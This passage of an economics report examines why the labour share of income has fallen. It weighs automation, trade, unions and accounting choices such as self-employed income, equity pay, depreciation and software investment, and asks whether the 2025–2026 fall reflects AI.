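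Grossman and Oberfield calculated what Autor and Salomons would have found if all technological progress had been of this kind. With an elasticity of 0.65 and a labor share of 65 percent, the coefficient linking productivity growth to the labor share would have been (0.65 − 1) / 0.65, or −0.54. Autor and Salomons found −0.58, which is very close to what one would expect if automation had left the national labor share unchanged.

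The method can't measure automation's effect, so this doesn't prove that there was none. Studies of local labor markets are more informative because local wages can adjust, but these studies still miss changes that affect the whole country. Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible root cause of the decline, but acknowledges that this isn't necessarily the dominant view among economists.

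### Offshoring and import competition

Trade could lower a rich country's labor share by moving its most labor-intensive work abroad. The timing fits, since China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as the US share began its long fall. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin found in 2013 that the labor share had fallen more in US industries where import competition had grown more. Christian vom Lehn later found a similar pattern using China's exports to other rich countries, which helps rule out problems within American industries as the reason imports grew.

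Grossman and Oberfield also review contrary evidence. Autor and colleagues found no sign that the labor share fell more in manufacturing industries that faced more Chinese competition. Industries whose jobs are easiest to move abroad, because they need little face-to-face contact, didn't have larger declines either.

Estimates of the overall effect are scarce. In a model by Chang Sun, lower barriers to multinational companies reduced the average country's labor share by 1.2 points, because these companies use more machinery than the local firms they displace. Another study examines how trade affected the labor share through the price of raw materials, which rose as China grew. The labor share in an industry with an average increase in the price of its imported materials fell 6.2 points relative to an industry with no increase. Like Autor and Salomons's result, this compares industries and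 doesn't show how the overall labor share changed.

The main problem with trade as an explanation is that the labor share fell in poorer countries as well as rich ones. Karabarbounis points out that if rich countries had simply sent labor-intensive work to poorer ones, the share should have risen in the poorer countries. Instead it fell in China, India, Mexico and Thailand. It also fell in US construction and health care, which face little foreign competition. Trade may still have contributed in other ways, such as by making imported machines cheaper, and Karabarbounis considers its role an open question.

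### Weaker unions and bargaining power

About a third of American private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s, but only 6 percent did by 2019. Henry Farber and colleagues found that, from 1929 onwards, US states with higher union membership tended to have higher labor shares, even after accounting for lasting differences between states. To test whether unions were the cause, they looked at two occasions when federal policy raised membership, through the 1935 law that legalized union organizing and through a wartime board that promoted unions at defense contractors, and found the same relationship.

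For a rough idea of the size, suppose union members earned 20 percent more than similar workers, the middle of the usual estimates for the years when unions were strongest. If membership fell from a third of workers to 6 percent and nothing else changed, average pay would be about 5 percent lower, and a labor share of 60 percent would fall by 3 points. But firms would probably respond to cheaper labor by using more of it. With an elasticity of 0.65, the labor share would then fall by less than half a point. However, some nonunion firms match union pay to keep unions out, which would make the true effect larger.

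The timing fits this explanation poorly, because US union membership declined fastest after the mid-1970s, while most of the fall in the BLS labor share came after 2000. The pattern across countries doesn't clearly support it either. Karabarbounis notes that the labor share also fell in Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia, where collective bargaining still covers a large and fairly stable part of the workforce. Minimum wages fell relative to typical pay in Australia, France and the United States and rose in Canada, Korea and Spain, yet the labor share fell in all six.

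Several studies find that local labor markets have become less concentrated in recent decades, which is evidence against the idea that employers have gained power because workers have fewer firms to choose from. Karabarbounis thinks employers' power has more likely declined, because the internet has made it easier to look for another job.

### Why the explanations add up to more than the fall

Estimates for just three explanations of the labor share's decline sum to more than 100 percent. Karabarbounis and Neiman attribute about half of the global decline to cheaper capital goods. Glover and Short attribute 59 percent of the US decline since 1980 to an aging workforce, because older workers change jobs less often, which gives them less leverage over their pay. Elsby and colleagues attribute about a third of the US decline to the way the BLS counts the income of the self-employed. The studies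 cover different places and periods, so the sum shouldn't be taken literally, but they leave little of the decline for robots, imports, unions or the growing markups of dominant firms to explain.

Grossman and Oberfield offer two reasons for the overcounting. One is that most studies examine intermediate causes without tracing them back to their origin. Better computers, for example, can replace workers directly, help the largest firms grow, and make it easier to move work abroad, which weakens unions. Four studies might each measure one of these effects correctly, yet all count much of the same decline.

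The other is selection. Economists wanted to explain a fall in the labor share, so they looked for forces that would lower it and may have dropped projects on forces that raised it. If such upward forces exist, the downward ones really could add up to more than the net decline. For example, rising education might have held up the labor share while automation pushed it down.

Grossman and Oberfield also thought a continued decline was unlikely. When labor takes an unusually large share of income, firms have more reason to invent ways to use less of it, and when machines make skills more valuable, people stay in school longer. They argued that responses like these had kept the share within a narrow range for a century. The BLS share has since dropped from about 58 percent in 2020 to 52.7 percent. The evidence so far favors those who expected the decline to continue, but this isn't a fair test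 yet, because the pandemic made the 2020 figure unusually high and such responses take many years.

### The fall of 2025 and 2026

Few economists blame AI for most of the latest fall. In *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the fall largely predate the AI boom. He attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, heavy capital spending, and restrained hiring by companies that had taken on too many people after the pandemic. He thinks AI has so far contributed mainly by concentrating gains in fewer firms. Still, he thinks the labor share could keep falling, and he sees no reason it would stop at 50 percent.

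Other evidence on timing supports him. Phillips quotes Michael Feroli, an economist at JPMorgan, who found that the rate of return on capital in nonfinancial companies had moved to a higher level since the pandemic. That shift began before many firms were using generative AI. Productivity growth has also been close to normal, at 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 compared with an average of 2.2 percent since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The productivity figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because automation can lower the labor share while barely raising productivity.

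Goldman Sachs gives automation a larger role, but over a much longer period. *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank's economist Abhay Duggirala studied a 7.5-point fall in the labor share since the 1990s. He attributed about 40 percent of the fall to measurement, and the remaining 4.5 points mostly to higher markups, automation and workers' weaker bargaining power. Most of that period came before generative AI, so his analysis offers little evidence about what changed in 2025.

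Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr reached a similar view in a November 2026 speech. According to EconoTimes, he said the decline had sped up after the pandemic and become particularly steep in the past year, and that a downward trend remains after adjusting for how statisticians divide income between labor and capital. He attributed the decline to technology, industries with fewer competitors, and weaker bargaining power for workers. He did not say that AI had already caused the fall. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) quotes him as seeing "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, but also signs that AI is replacing some younger and less experienced ones. He worried that AI could strengthen the same trends if a few companies end up controlling it.

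The model of Korinek and colleagues gives a rough check on these judgments. It implies that AI has lowered the labor share by 0.2 to 0.8 points so far. The BLS share fell by about 1.5 points in the two years to the third quarter of 2026, so even the top of that range would explain only about half of the fall. The model assumes how AI affects the share rather than measuring it, but it shows that both sides could be partly right, because AI may have added to a fall that would have happened anyway.

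### False alarms

The labor share fell by about 8 points from 2000 to 2013, a decline too long to dismiss as a dip. This is the clearest example of how the labor share can give a false alarm, because anyone who read the decline as a sign of transformative automation would have done so at least a decade before broadly capable AI existed. By late 2024, almost nine tenths of the decline since 1960 had already happened.

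Most of the suspected causes are still at work. Firms continue to install robots and conventional software, and the workforce is still aging. Union decline is a partial exception, because membership is now so low that it can't fall much further. So it would be unsurprising if the labor share fell by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

Ordinary automation is the hardest of these causes to separate from AI. When a company replaces a clerk with software, the statistics record lower pay and higher capital income whether the software is a scheduling program from 2010 or an AI agent. Comparing countries and industries could help, since a fall in labor's share caused by AI should be largest where firms use AI most. But Autor and Salomons's result shows that such comparisons can reveal where a technology has reduced labor's share relative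 to other countries or industries without revealing whether it has reduced the share in the whole economy.

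## Whose income counts as labor income?

The labor share can also fall because statisticians record some pay for work as capital income. They know the wages companies pay fairly precisely, but they have to estimate how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work. Tax law also gives business owners and well-paid employees reasons to take part of their pay in forms that payroll records miss. Correcting any one of these problems removes roughly a fifth to a third of the US decline in the series it applies to. During an AI boom, these problems could exaggerate a fall in the labor share or hide one.

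### A plumber's income

A self-employed plumber earns $100,000 a year after paying for materials. Some of this pays for her work and some is a return on her van and tools, but no transaction separates the two. Economists call such earnings mixed income.

Suppose the rest of the economy is one company with a value added of $900,000. It has nine employees, who each work 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour, so they earn $540,000 in total, or 60 percent of the company's value added. The plumber works 2,500 hours. The economy's income is $1 million, and its labor share depends on how statisticians treat her:

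| Treatment of the plumber's $100,000 | Counted as labor income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Count none of it as labor income | $0 | 54% |
| Count all of it | $100,000 | 64% |
| Apply the company's labor share | $60,000 | 60% |
| Credit her with an employee's hourly pay | $75,000 | 61.5% |

The first treatment clearly understates labor income, and the second clearly overstates it. The third assumes that a plumber working alone uses labor and capital in the same proportions as a large company. The fourth, which the BLS uses, doesn't depend on her own earnings. If she makes only $70,000 in a bad year, the BLS method still counts $75,000 as her labor income, which implies that her van and tools earned minus $5,000.

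### Differences between countries

The choice matters most in poor countries, where more people work for themselves. In United Nations data from around 1990, employee compensation ranged from 5 percent of GDP in Ghana to 77 percent in Ukraine, and it tended to be lower in poorer countries. *Getting Income Shares Right* (Gollin 2002) argued that much of this gap came from leaving self-employed people's income out of labor income. At least three quarters of manufacturing workers in Ghana, Bangladesh and Nigeria were self-employed, compared with fewer than one in fifty in the United States.

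He first checked whether poor countries had low shares simply because they had more farms and fewer offices. When he recalculated each country's share using the American mix of industries, most shares barely changed. He then tried the three other treatments in the 31 countries with suitable data:

| Treatment of self-employed income | Average labor share | Standard deviation across countries | United States, 1992 |
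|---|---|---|---|
| Count none | 47.2% | 13.7 points | 60.4% |
| Count all | 74.5% | 11.0 points | 77.3% |
| Apply the labor share of the rest of the economy | 67.5% | 10.7 points | 74.3% |
| Credit average employee pay (19 countries) | 65.4% | 10.9 points | 66.4% |

The standard deviation, which measures how far countries typically lie from the average, falls by about a fifth under each adjustment, or by a quarter to a third without Botswana, an outlier. Labor shares therefore still vary a good deal across countries. Gollin's more important result is that the adjusted shares no longer rise with national income, which makes it more plausible that labor's share is similar in rich and poor countries.

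The US column is a warning about levels. The same economy in the same year has a labor share of anywhere from 60 to 77 percent, a wider range than the entire decline in the BLS series since 1960. (Part of the range has another source, since the two middle treatments also remove some taxes from the denominator.)

Gollin's work also shows how the simplest measure, employees' compensation divided by GDP, can mislead over time. It rises when people leave family businesses for company jobs, even if they do the same work for the same income. If AI led many people to leave companies and work for themselves, the measure would fall, even if their work and income stayed the same.

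### How the BLS method exaggerated the US decline

Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, compared the BLS series with alternatives for the same nonfarm business sector:

| Treatment of self-employed income | Average, 1948–1987 | Average, 2010–2012 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit an employee's hourly pay (BLS) | 64.6% | 58.3% | −6.4 |
| Apply the economy-wide labor share | 62.7% | 58.1% | −4.7 |
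| Assume the same return on capital as at other firms | 62.9% | 59.3% | −3.6 |
| Leave out the self-employed's labor income | 57.1% | 53.3% | −3.9 |

The second and third rows are the basis for their estimate that the BLS method accounts for about a third of the published decline. From 1981 to 1991, as in the plumber's bad year, the BLS credited the country's self-employed with more labor income than their total income, which implied that their capital income was negative. The share of their income that it counted as labor income fell from 121 percent in 1987 to 55 percent in 2012.

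The likely reason is that top incomes grew faster than the rest. Between 1948 and 2010, the share of self-employment income going to people outside the top 1 percent fell from 74 to 45 percent. A partner in an investment firm may earn many times the average employee's hourly pay, but the BLS method counts only that average as the partner's labor income.

The BLS figure exaggerates the decline mostly because it started too high. Before 1988, it averaged almost 2 points more than the two alternatives, but by 2010–2012 it was within about a point of both. The method is therefore a good reason to doubt the size of the decline since the 1980s, but it gives little reason to dismiss the fall after 2000. The share paid to employees, which doesn't require an assumption about self-employed income, also fell.

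Elsby and colleagues suggested that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopt one of the alternatives, but the bureau still used its old method in its August 2026 release.

The choice also affects whether the labor share appears to have fallen in other countries. Marginal Revolution's *The labor share is not in general falling* (2019) quotes research by Gilbert Cette, Lorraine Koehl and Thomas Philippon, who corrected for self-employment, housing income and the choice of start and end dates. They found no general decline in advanced economies, which made the US fall after 2000 a puzzle.

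### Owners who take their pay as profit

Economists can avoid the guess by studying only corporations, whose owners count as employees when they draw a salary. But as the economist Jared Bernstein points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, many owners can choose whether to call their income salary or profit.

The choice depends on how the government taxes the business. An ordinary company, or C corporation, pays corporate tax on its profit, and its shareholders pay tax again on dividends. In a pass-through business, the profit goes straight onto the owners' personal tax returns. The two main kinds are partnerships and S corporations, which are legally corporations but don't pay corporate income tax. In 2017, a high-earning owner of a C corporation lost about 50 percent of an extra dollar to federal tax if it came as a dividend and 43 percent if it came as salary. For the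 owner of an S corporation, profit was cheaper, at 40 percent against 43. (Congress has since cut the corporate tax rate, so these margins have changed.)

Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, used tax records to measure how owners respond. They followed 183,000 firms that switched from C to S corporation between 2000 and 2012, comparing each firm before and after the switch and adjusting for changes common to all firms in a given year. In the year of the switch, reported pay fell by about 2.3 percent of sales and profit rose by a matching amount. Relabeling pay as profit is the most plausible explanation for such abrupt changes in both.

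The effect was largest in small firms and absent in those with sales above $100 million. Weighted by size, it averaged 1.22 percent of sales. S corporations sold $8.12 trillion of goods and services in 2017, so about $99 billion of their reported profit was pay. Counting that amount as labor income raises the labor share of the corporate sector by 0.89 percentage points.

A second correction deals with partnerships, such as law firms, consultancies and hedge funds. Official statistics place them outside the corporate sector, so as more of these labor-intensive businesses chose partnership over incorporation, the remaining corporations had a lower average labor share. Returning the growth in partnerships since 1986 to the corporate sector adds 0.79 points to its labor share.

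Together, the corrections reduce the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017 from 5.0 to 3.4 points, so they account for 32 percent of it. Other reasonable assumptions give 27 to 40 percent. The S corporation figure is based on observed behavior, although firms that choose to switch may be unusually keen to save tax. The partnership figure is less certain, because Smith and colleagues had no comparable switches to study and assumed that partners would split their income between salary and profit as owners of similarly sized S corporations do.

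The $99 billion applies to the BLS series, but the other results don't apply directly because the series already includes partnerships. That $99 billion was about 0.7 percent of nonfarm business output in 2017. The relabeling also happened slowly. Even the full 1.6 points, spread over 39 years, is only 0.04 points a year, far too little to explain a fall like that of 2025 and 2026 unless owners suddenly changed their behavior.

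### Pay in shares and options

Large companies have a different way of paying people outside the wage bill, which is to give them part of the company. When the national accounts record this pay, and whether they record it at all, depends on its legal form:

- A *nonqualified stock option* lets an employee buy shares at a fixed price. According to BEA's *Compensation of Employees* (2019), a handbook from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, the employee's gain counts as wages when they exercise the option.
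- An *incentive stock option* works similarly, but the tax authorities treat the gain as a capital gain when the employee sells the shares. It never counts as wages.
- A *restricted stock unit* is a promise of shares to an employee who stays long enough. NASPP's *Tax Withholding and Reporting for Equity Awards*, from an association of stock plan professionals, explains that the shares count as wages when the employee receives them, usually at vesting, the date when the right to them becomes final.

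Suppose an engineer receives restricted stock units worth $100,000 in 2022, and the shares are worth $400,000 when they vest in 2026. The accounts show no pay from them in 2022 and $400,000 of wages in 2026, though the engineer may have earned the grant over four years of work and $300,000 of the total comes from a rise in the share price. In *Stock Options*, a presentation for the BEA, Wilcox (2003) called it conceptually incorrect to treat options this way, because the gain isn't income from production in the period when the employee exercises the option. He thought the cost should be spread over several years.

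Pay from an incentive option is never counted as labor income. The company records a higher profit than if it had paid the same person in cash, so the pay is counted in the capital share instead. Marginal Revolution's *Capital Gains Can Be Labor Income* (2026) cites this as one reason to think the labor share has fallen less than the official figures show.

*Human Capitalists* (Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan, 2022) is the main attempt to measure the missing stock pay. It uses the disclosures US companies must make of how many shares they have set aside for employees, covering manufacturing firms from 1960 to 2019. To estimate each year's new grants, it divides the value of the reserved shares by six, a little more than the average number of years before a company grants them. The estimated grants rose from less than 1 percent of manufacturing value added before 1980 to about 7 percent in 2019.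 In recent years, 78 percent went to employees below the top executives.

Adding equity grants to wages reduces the fall in manufacturing's labor share since the 1980s by 32 percent in Census data, which contain no equity pay, and by 20 percent in BEA data, which already include some. People usually quote the 32 percent figure, but the 20 percent figure is a better guide to how much official labor shares miss, though it applies only to manufacturing.

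Eisfeldt and colleagues estimate that official pay data capture only about 35 percent of current grants. They reason that about a third of grants take the incentive form and never count as wages, while the rest count about five years later. Grants were growing by about 12 percent a year, so those made five years earlier were only about 55 percent as large as current ones. Two thirds of 55 percent is 37 percent, close to their estimate.

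This calculation leaves out changes in share prices after the grant. In the engineer's case, the accounts eventually recorded four times the grant's original value. According to the study, US employees reported only $55 billion a year from exercising nonqualified options between 2008 and 2017, compared with an estimated $100 billion of equity grants in manufacturing alone. But the $55 billion excludes restricted stock units, which also count as wages, so the actual gap is smaller.

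The economist Eric Zwick, who co-wrote the pass-through study, is more confident. In *Comments on "Human Capitalists"* (2022), he calculated that undoing the whole decline in the corporate labor share would take $556 billion of missing pay in 2017, or 34 percent of corporate profits. Undoing a third of it would take 11 percent, which is close to the 10 percent of public companies' shares that *Human Capitalists* estimates employees own. His calculation shows that the paper's claim is possible, but it relies on the paper's own 10 percent estimate.

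The labor share still declines in all three studies after the corrections. The corrections can't be added together to show that there was no decline, because they apply to different series: the BLS's nonfarm business sector, the corporate sector, and manufacturing.

### What an AI boom would do to the figures

The pass-through data end in 2017 and the equity data in 2019, so neither study measured pay during the current AI boom. The effects below are inferences from the accounting rules. The first measure is simply employees' compensation divided by gross domestic income.

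| Change | Simple measure | BLS series |
|---|---|---|
| A company replaces salary with shares that haven't vested | Falls | Falls |
| Shares vest, or employees exercise nonqualified options | Rises | Rises |
| An employee becomes a contractor at the same pay | Falls | Falls if the pay was above average, rises if below |
| A one-person firm earns more from the same hours | Falls | Falls |

Equity pay at AI companies would initially make the labor share look too low. This understatement is probably larger at start-ups than at established firms. Zwick cites a 2019 survey in which 90 percent of Silicon Valley companies granted options and 80 percent of those used incentive stock options, compared with 20 percent of public companies.

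But the amounts would have to be very large to affect the national labor share. US nonfarm business output is roughly $24 trillion a year. If 20,000 people at AI companies each received $1 million a year in shares that the accounts didn't record, the accounts would understate the labor share by less than 0.1 percentage points. A misleading fall of one point would take about $240 billion a year of unrecorded pay, which would require much of the corporate sector to switch from salaries to shares.

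Later in a boom, the bias can reverse. When share prices are high and employees cash in their equity, the wage figures include years of past pay and a good deal of luck all at once, which could hide a real fall in the labor share. Something like this seems to have happened during the dot-com boom. Elsby and colleagues found that a few industries in technology and investment banking accounted for around half of the rise and fall in employees' share of income between 1998 and 2003, which fits the heavy use of stock options. Measuring the decline from the 2001 peak therefore exaggerates it, and a crash in AI shares could produce another misleading fall.

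The first estimates of the labor share are especially unreliable when employees cash in many stock options. The BEA initially bases its wage figures on a monthly survey that leaves out bonuses and gains from options. More complete records arrive five months after the quarter ends, so a surge in these gains might appear in the labor share only after a revision.

Contractors affect the two measures differently. Suppose the average employee costs $50 an hour, and a company replaces an $80-an-hour programmer on its payroll with a contractor at the same rate. The simple measure no longer counts any of the $80 as labor income, while the BLS method counts $50 as labor income and the other $30 as capital income. But if a $25-an-hour clerk loses a job to AI and starts driving for a delivery app for the same pay, the BLS method counts the driver's work at $50 an hour. As displaced workers moved into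 badly paid self-employment, the BLS method would overstate labor income and could miss part of the fall that an early warning should detect.

**One-person firms that run on AI agents** are the hardest case. In the same example, a freelance software developer with the same income and hours replaces the plumber. AI agents then double her income to $200,000, after subtracting their cost, without her working longer. The BLS method still counts only $75,000 of her income as labor income, so the national labor share falls from 61.5 to 55.9 percent. If statisticians applied the company's labor share to her income, the national share would stay at 60 percent. If they counted all her income as labor income, it would rise from 64 to 67 percent.

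None of these answers is clearly right. If the extra $100,000 is a reward for her skill at directing the agents, the BLS method creates a false alarm. If it is a return on software she has built and owns, the fall in labor share is real and the other two methods miss it. If she incorporates as an S corporation, the split between labor and capital income will depend partly on which split lowers her taxes.

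Such firms would need to earn a great deal before they distorted the national figure. With the labor share at about 53 percent, the BLS series would fall by one percentage point if one-person firms added about $460 billion a year to output without anyone working more hours. That equals an extra $460,000 each for a million firms.

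## How much depends on depreciation, intangibles, housing and taxes?

The labor share can mislead even when statisticians record everybody's pay correctly, because they also have to decide what counts as income. The income in the denominator usually includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines, an estimated value for software that companies write for themselves, and taxes such as tariffs. Some versions also include the rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves. Depending on how economists treat these items, the US labor share has either fallen since the 1940s or hardly changed. These choices matter less for the fall after 2000, and they are unlikely to explain most of the drop in 2026.

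### Gross and net shares

If an economy produces 100 of output in a year and pays its workers 56, its gross labor share is 56 percent. But if its capital depreciates by 16 that year, it has to spend that much on replacements to keep its capital intact, which leaves 84 to consume or invest in new capital. The net labor share divides pay by this smaller amount, so it is 56 / 84, or 66.7 percent.

Now a company opens a data center that needs almost no staff. Its sales add 4 to output, but its short-lived chips also lose 4 in value over the year. Then:

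gross labor share = 56 / 104 = 53.8 percent

net labor share = 56 / (104 − 20) = 66.7 percent

The gross labor share has fallen by 2.2 points, although workers earn as much as before and the company has only recovered the cost of its chips.

The gross share better reflects how an economy produces things, while the net share better reflects who can spend the proceeds. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, gives the example of an industry where short-lived software performs most of the tasks. Capital's gross share is high there, but its net share may be low because the owners keep paying software engineers to replace the software. The gross share still matters to workers who lose their jobs to that software, such as travel agents.

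For the same reason, the gross share is better for detecting transformative AI. If output doubled to 200 while pay stayed at 56 and depreciation rose to 100, the gross labor share would fall from 56 to 28 percent. The net share would fall by only about 11 points, to 56 percent, even though machines would be doing most of the work.

The net share is also harder to measure because, as Karabarbounis points out, statistical agencies estimate depreciation rather than observe it. If they assume that AI chips last longer than they really do, they will understate depreciation and the net labor share will look too low. A failed investment, by contrast, raises the net share. If the data center had no customers, output would stay at 100 while depreciation rose to 20, so the net labor share would rise to 70 percent.

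### Has the net share fallen?

Bridgman (2014), in *Is Labor's Loss Capital's Gain?*, compared the gross and net labor shares of US corporations. Between 1975 and 2011, the gross share fell by 9 percent and the net share by 6 percent. The gross share ended at its lowest level on record, but the net share was no lower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

These declines are percentages of each share's starting level. Because the net share starts higher, this overstates the difference between the gross and net declines. If the gross share started at 65 percent and the net share at 75 percent, for example, they would fall by 5.9 and 4.5 percentage points, and depreciation would account for about a quarter of the gross decline rather than a third.

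The difference between the gross and net labor shares is larger in some other countries. Italy's gross share fell by 12 percent between 1980 and 2010, but Bridgman found no decline after subtracting depreciation and production taxes. In Japan, the net share rose while the gross share fell slightly. In Austria, the adjustments made almost no difference.

Karabarbounis and Neiman disagreed that accounting for depreciation makes much difference to the trend. In *Capital Depreciation and Labor Shares Around the World*, they found that gross and net labor shares had generally fallen together in most countries over the previous four decades.

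Much of this disagreement is about the starting date. Karabarbounis and Neiman's data begin in 1975, when the net labor share was close to its postwar peak in most of the large rich countries that Rognlie studied. Much of the gap between gross and net shares had opened before then. For US nonfinancial corporations, Grossman and Oberfield report that both shares fell by 6 to 7 percentage points from the 1980s to the 2010s. The fall in recent decades therefore can't easily be dismissed as an effect of depreciation, though depreciation is a good reason to doubt that labor's share is at a record low.

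### Housing

The rent that homeowners implicitly pay themselves counts almost entirely as capital income, and Rognlie found that this matters a great deal over long periods. In the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, housing's part of the net capital share grew from about 3 percentage points in 1950 to nearly 10 in 2010. The part from all other industries didn't grow at all. His averages for the United States show a similar pattern:

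| Net capital share, US private sector | 1950s | 1970s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 5.3% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Everything else | 22.0% | 18.6% | 19.4% |
| Total | 27.3% | 24.2% | 27.6% |

He attributes much of housing's growth to scarcer land and more expensive construction. He also notes that many people own homes, so this income doesn't fit the usual story of workers against capitalists. Karabarbounis replies that workers receive dividends and interest too, which in his view makes the labor share a poor measure of inequality but doesn't justify leaving out housing. A simpler reason to leave it out when looking for automation is that rising land values can lower the labor share even if technology doesn't change.

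Homeowners' implicit rent can't explain the decline in the Bureau of Labor Statistics series, because the series excludes it, but it affects measures of the whole economy. In Karabarbounis's data, excluding housing reduces the fall in the economy-wide labor share since 1946 from 6.5 to 4.5 percentage points. But between 1996 and 2022, the share fell slightly faster without housing (2.0 points per decade) than with it (1.8).

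### Counting software as investment

Suppose a company has an output of 100 and pays its workers 60, including 10 to programmers who write software for the company's own use. Under the old US rules, this software didn't count as output because the company didn't sell it, so the labor share was 60 percent. Statisticians now treat the software as an investment, like a new machine. They add its value of 10 to output and assign the extra income to the company's owners. Output rises to 110 while pay stays at 60, so the labor share falls to 54.5 percent.

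Software that a company buys has a similar effect. Statisticians no longer subtract it when calculating the company's value added, though they still subtract the flour a bakery buys.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis made this change for software in 1999 and for research and development (R&D) and artistic works in 2013, and recalculated earlier years to match. The change lowered the labor share more in later years because these intangibles grew from 8 percent of US investment in 1947 to 27 percent in 2017.

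In *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2019) reversed the change to calculate the labor share under the old rules. By their economy-wide measure, the official data show a fall from 54.2 percent in 1947 to about 51 percent in 2017. Under the old rules, the labor share had no trend, either economy-wide or for corporations alone. R&D accounted for the decline before the 1980s, and software accounted for it afterward. In the version published in *Econometrica* in 2020, they reported the same result over 90 years. They concluded that the decline comes from the accounting and has no economic cause.

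Their figures for US private industries allow a simple check of the size of the effect:

| Employees' pay as a share of value added | 1947 | 2017 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intangibles as an expense (old rules) | 51.5% | 52.3% | +0.8 |
| Intangibles as investment (current rules) | 51.1% | 49.8% | −1.3 |

The new rules added about 2 points to the decline over 70 years. That accounts for the whole decline in this series, but the BLS series fell by about 8 points between 2000 and 2013 alone. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the accounting change doesn't explain shorter-term movements, including the fall in the 2000s.

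Other evidence also supports a weaker version of their claim. Atkeson (2020), in *Alternative Facts Regarding the Labor Share*, avoided the problem by measuring capital income as corporate taxes plus payouts to investors, a sum that doesn't depend on how statisticians classify software. According to Grossman and Oberfield, he found that the labor share was low compared with the 1970s and 1980s but within its longer historical range.

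### Is the new rule wrong?

Koh and colleagues also argue that the Bureau of Economic Analysis shouldn't assign all the income from intangibles to capital, because founders and engineers often own part of the company. They prefer to assign 59 percent of it to labor, matching the share of R&D spending that goes to wages. In the example above, labor income would then be 65.9 out of 110, or 59.9 percent, and the effect of the new rule would almost vanish.

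This correction counts another 5.9 as labor income, but the programmers' wages are already part of the original 60. Adding the 5.9 makes sense only if workers also own 59 percent of the software they produce. That may be true at a young start-up, but Eisfeldt and colleagues estimated that employees own about 10 percent of public companies' shares. If workers owned 10 percent of the software, the labor share in the example would be 55.5 percent. Koh and colleagues concede that the split of costs may differ from the split of ownership, but they also found no trend when they used data on share-based pay at listed companies.

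Karabarbounis defends the new rule of counting software as investment and its returns as capital income, because software that lasts for years earns money for its owners. He also objects more generally to leaving investment out of income. If an economy produces 100, pays workers 60 and invests 20, labor's share of the remaining 80 is 75 percent. If companies then invest only 10 and pay the other 10 as dividends, labor's share falls to 60 out of 90, or 67 percent, even though neither production nor pay has changed.

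He also argues that the labor share fell in too many countries for measurement to be the main reason. That argument is less convincing here, because statistical agencies follow a common international manual, the System of National Accounts, and a change in its rules can lower the measured share in many countries at once.

The new rule seems right in principle, but it makes comparisons over time harder. Part of the long decline in the labor share reflects companies producing more software and research, rather than workers losing income they would otherwise have had.

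### Training models and building data centers

Statisticians classify AI spending under the same rules. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model is in principle an investment, like writing software in-house. Chips and data centers are investments by their owners. But the fee a company pays to use somebody else's model is normally a current expense.

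The effect of model training on the labor share depends on how much of the developer's spending goes to pay, because statisticians value most in-house software and research at cost plus a markup. If output is again 100 and pay is 56, adding 2 of model training hardly changes the labor share when 59 percent of the training cost is pay, as in ordinary R&D. If only 20 percent is pay and computing makes up most of the rest, the share falls to 55.3 percent. Reading that fall as a sign that AI was replacing workers across the economy would be a false alarm, since it would come entirely from building AI.

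Data centers lower the gross share, as in the earlier example, if customers pay enough to cover the depreciation. The effect is probably still small. Bontadini and colleagues put worldwide sales of AI chips at about $180 billion in 2025. If US data centers had bought all of them and the chips lost 30 percent of their value each year, first-year depreciation would be $54 billion. Recovering that from customers would lower a labor share of 53 percent by about 0.1 percentage points. If purchases continued at the same level for many years, annual depreciation would approach $180 billion and the effect would approach 0.4 points.

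Even the larger figure is well below the 1.5-point fall in the BLS series over the two years to the third quarter of 2026. But it leaves out buildings and power equipment, and it would grow if companies bought more chips each year.

### Buying AI or investing in it

Consider a law firm with a value added of 100 and pay of 60. It uses AI to replace employees who earned 10. The firm's labor share now depends on how it gets the AI:

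| How the law firm gets its AI | Value added | Pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a system it owns | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Pays an AI company 10 in fees | 90 | 50 | 55.6% |

In the second case, the fee is a purchase from another firm, so it reduces the law firm's value added and raises the AI company's by the same amount. If the AI company pays 1 of the 10 to its own workers, the two firms together pay workers 51 out of a combined value added of 100, a labor share of 51 percent.

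The national labor share is therefore about right, but the industry figures aren't. Bontadini and colleagues explain that AI's income appears to be concentrated among the companies that sell it, while its role among the companies that use it looks too small. This makes it harder to detect AI's effect by comparing industries.

The same can happen between countries. If the law firm is French and the AI company American, France's labor share falls less than it would if French firms owned their AI, and the American share falls more. Tax planning can partly reverse this. *Accounting for Factorless Income* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2018) cites evidence that US multinationals have increasingly moved income from intellectual property to low-tax countries, which makes the US labor share look higher than it is. AI companies could do the same with income from their models.

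The line between expenses and investment is also unclear. Under the 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts, a long-term contract for dedicated cloud hardware counts as the customer's investment if the customer bears the risk of owning it. A software license of a year or more is also the customer's asset. But paying for each use of an AI model, the most common arrangement, is still an expense.

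Some of these fees pay for something durable, such as a model that a company has trained further on its own documents. Bontadini and colleagues argue that agencies should count such fees as investment, but agencies would first have to identify them. Until they do, measured output is too low and the measured labor share slightly too high.

### Income that nobody can explain

Instead of counting everything that isn't pay as capital income, economists can estimate what companies' capital costs them and see whether pay and capital costs add up to total income. They usually don't. Karabarbounis and Neiman call the remainder "factorless income":

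factorless income = Y − WL − RK

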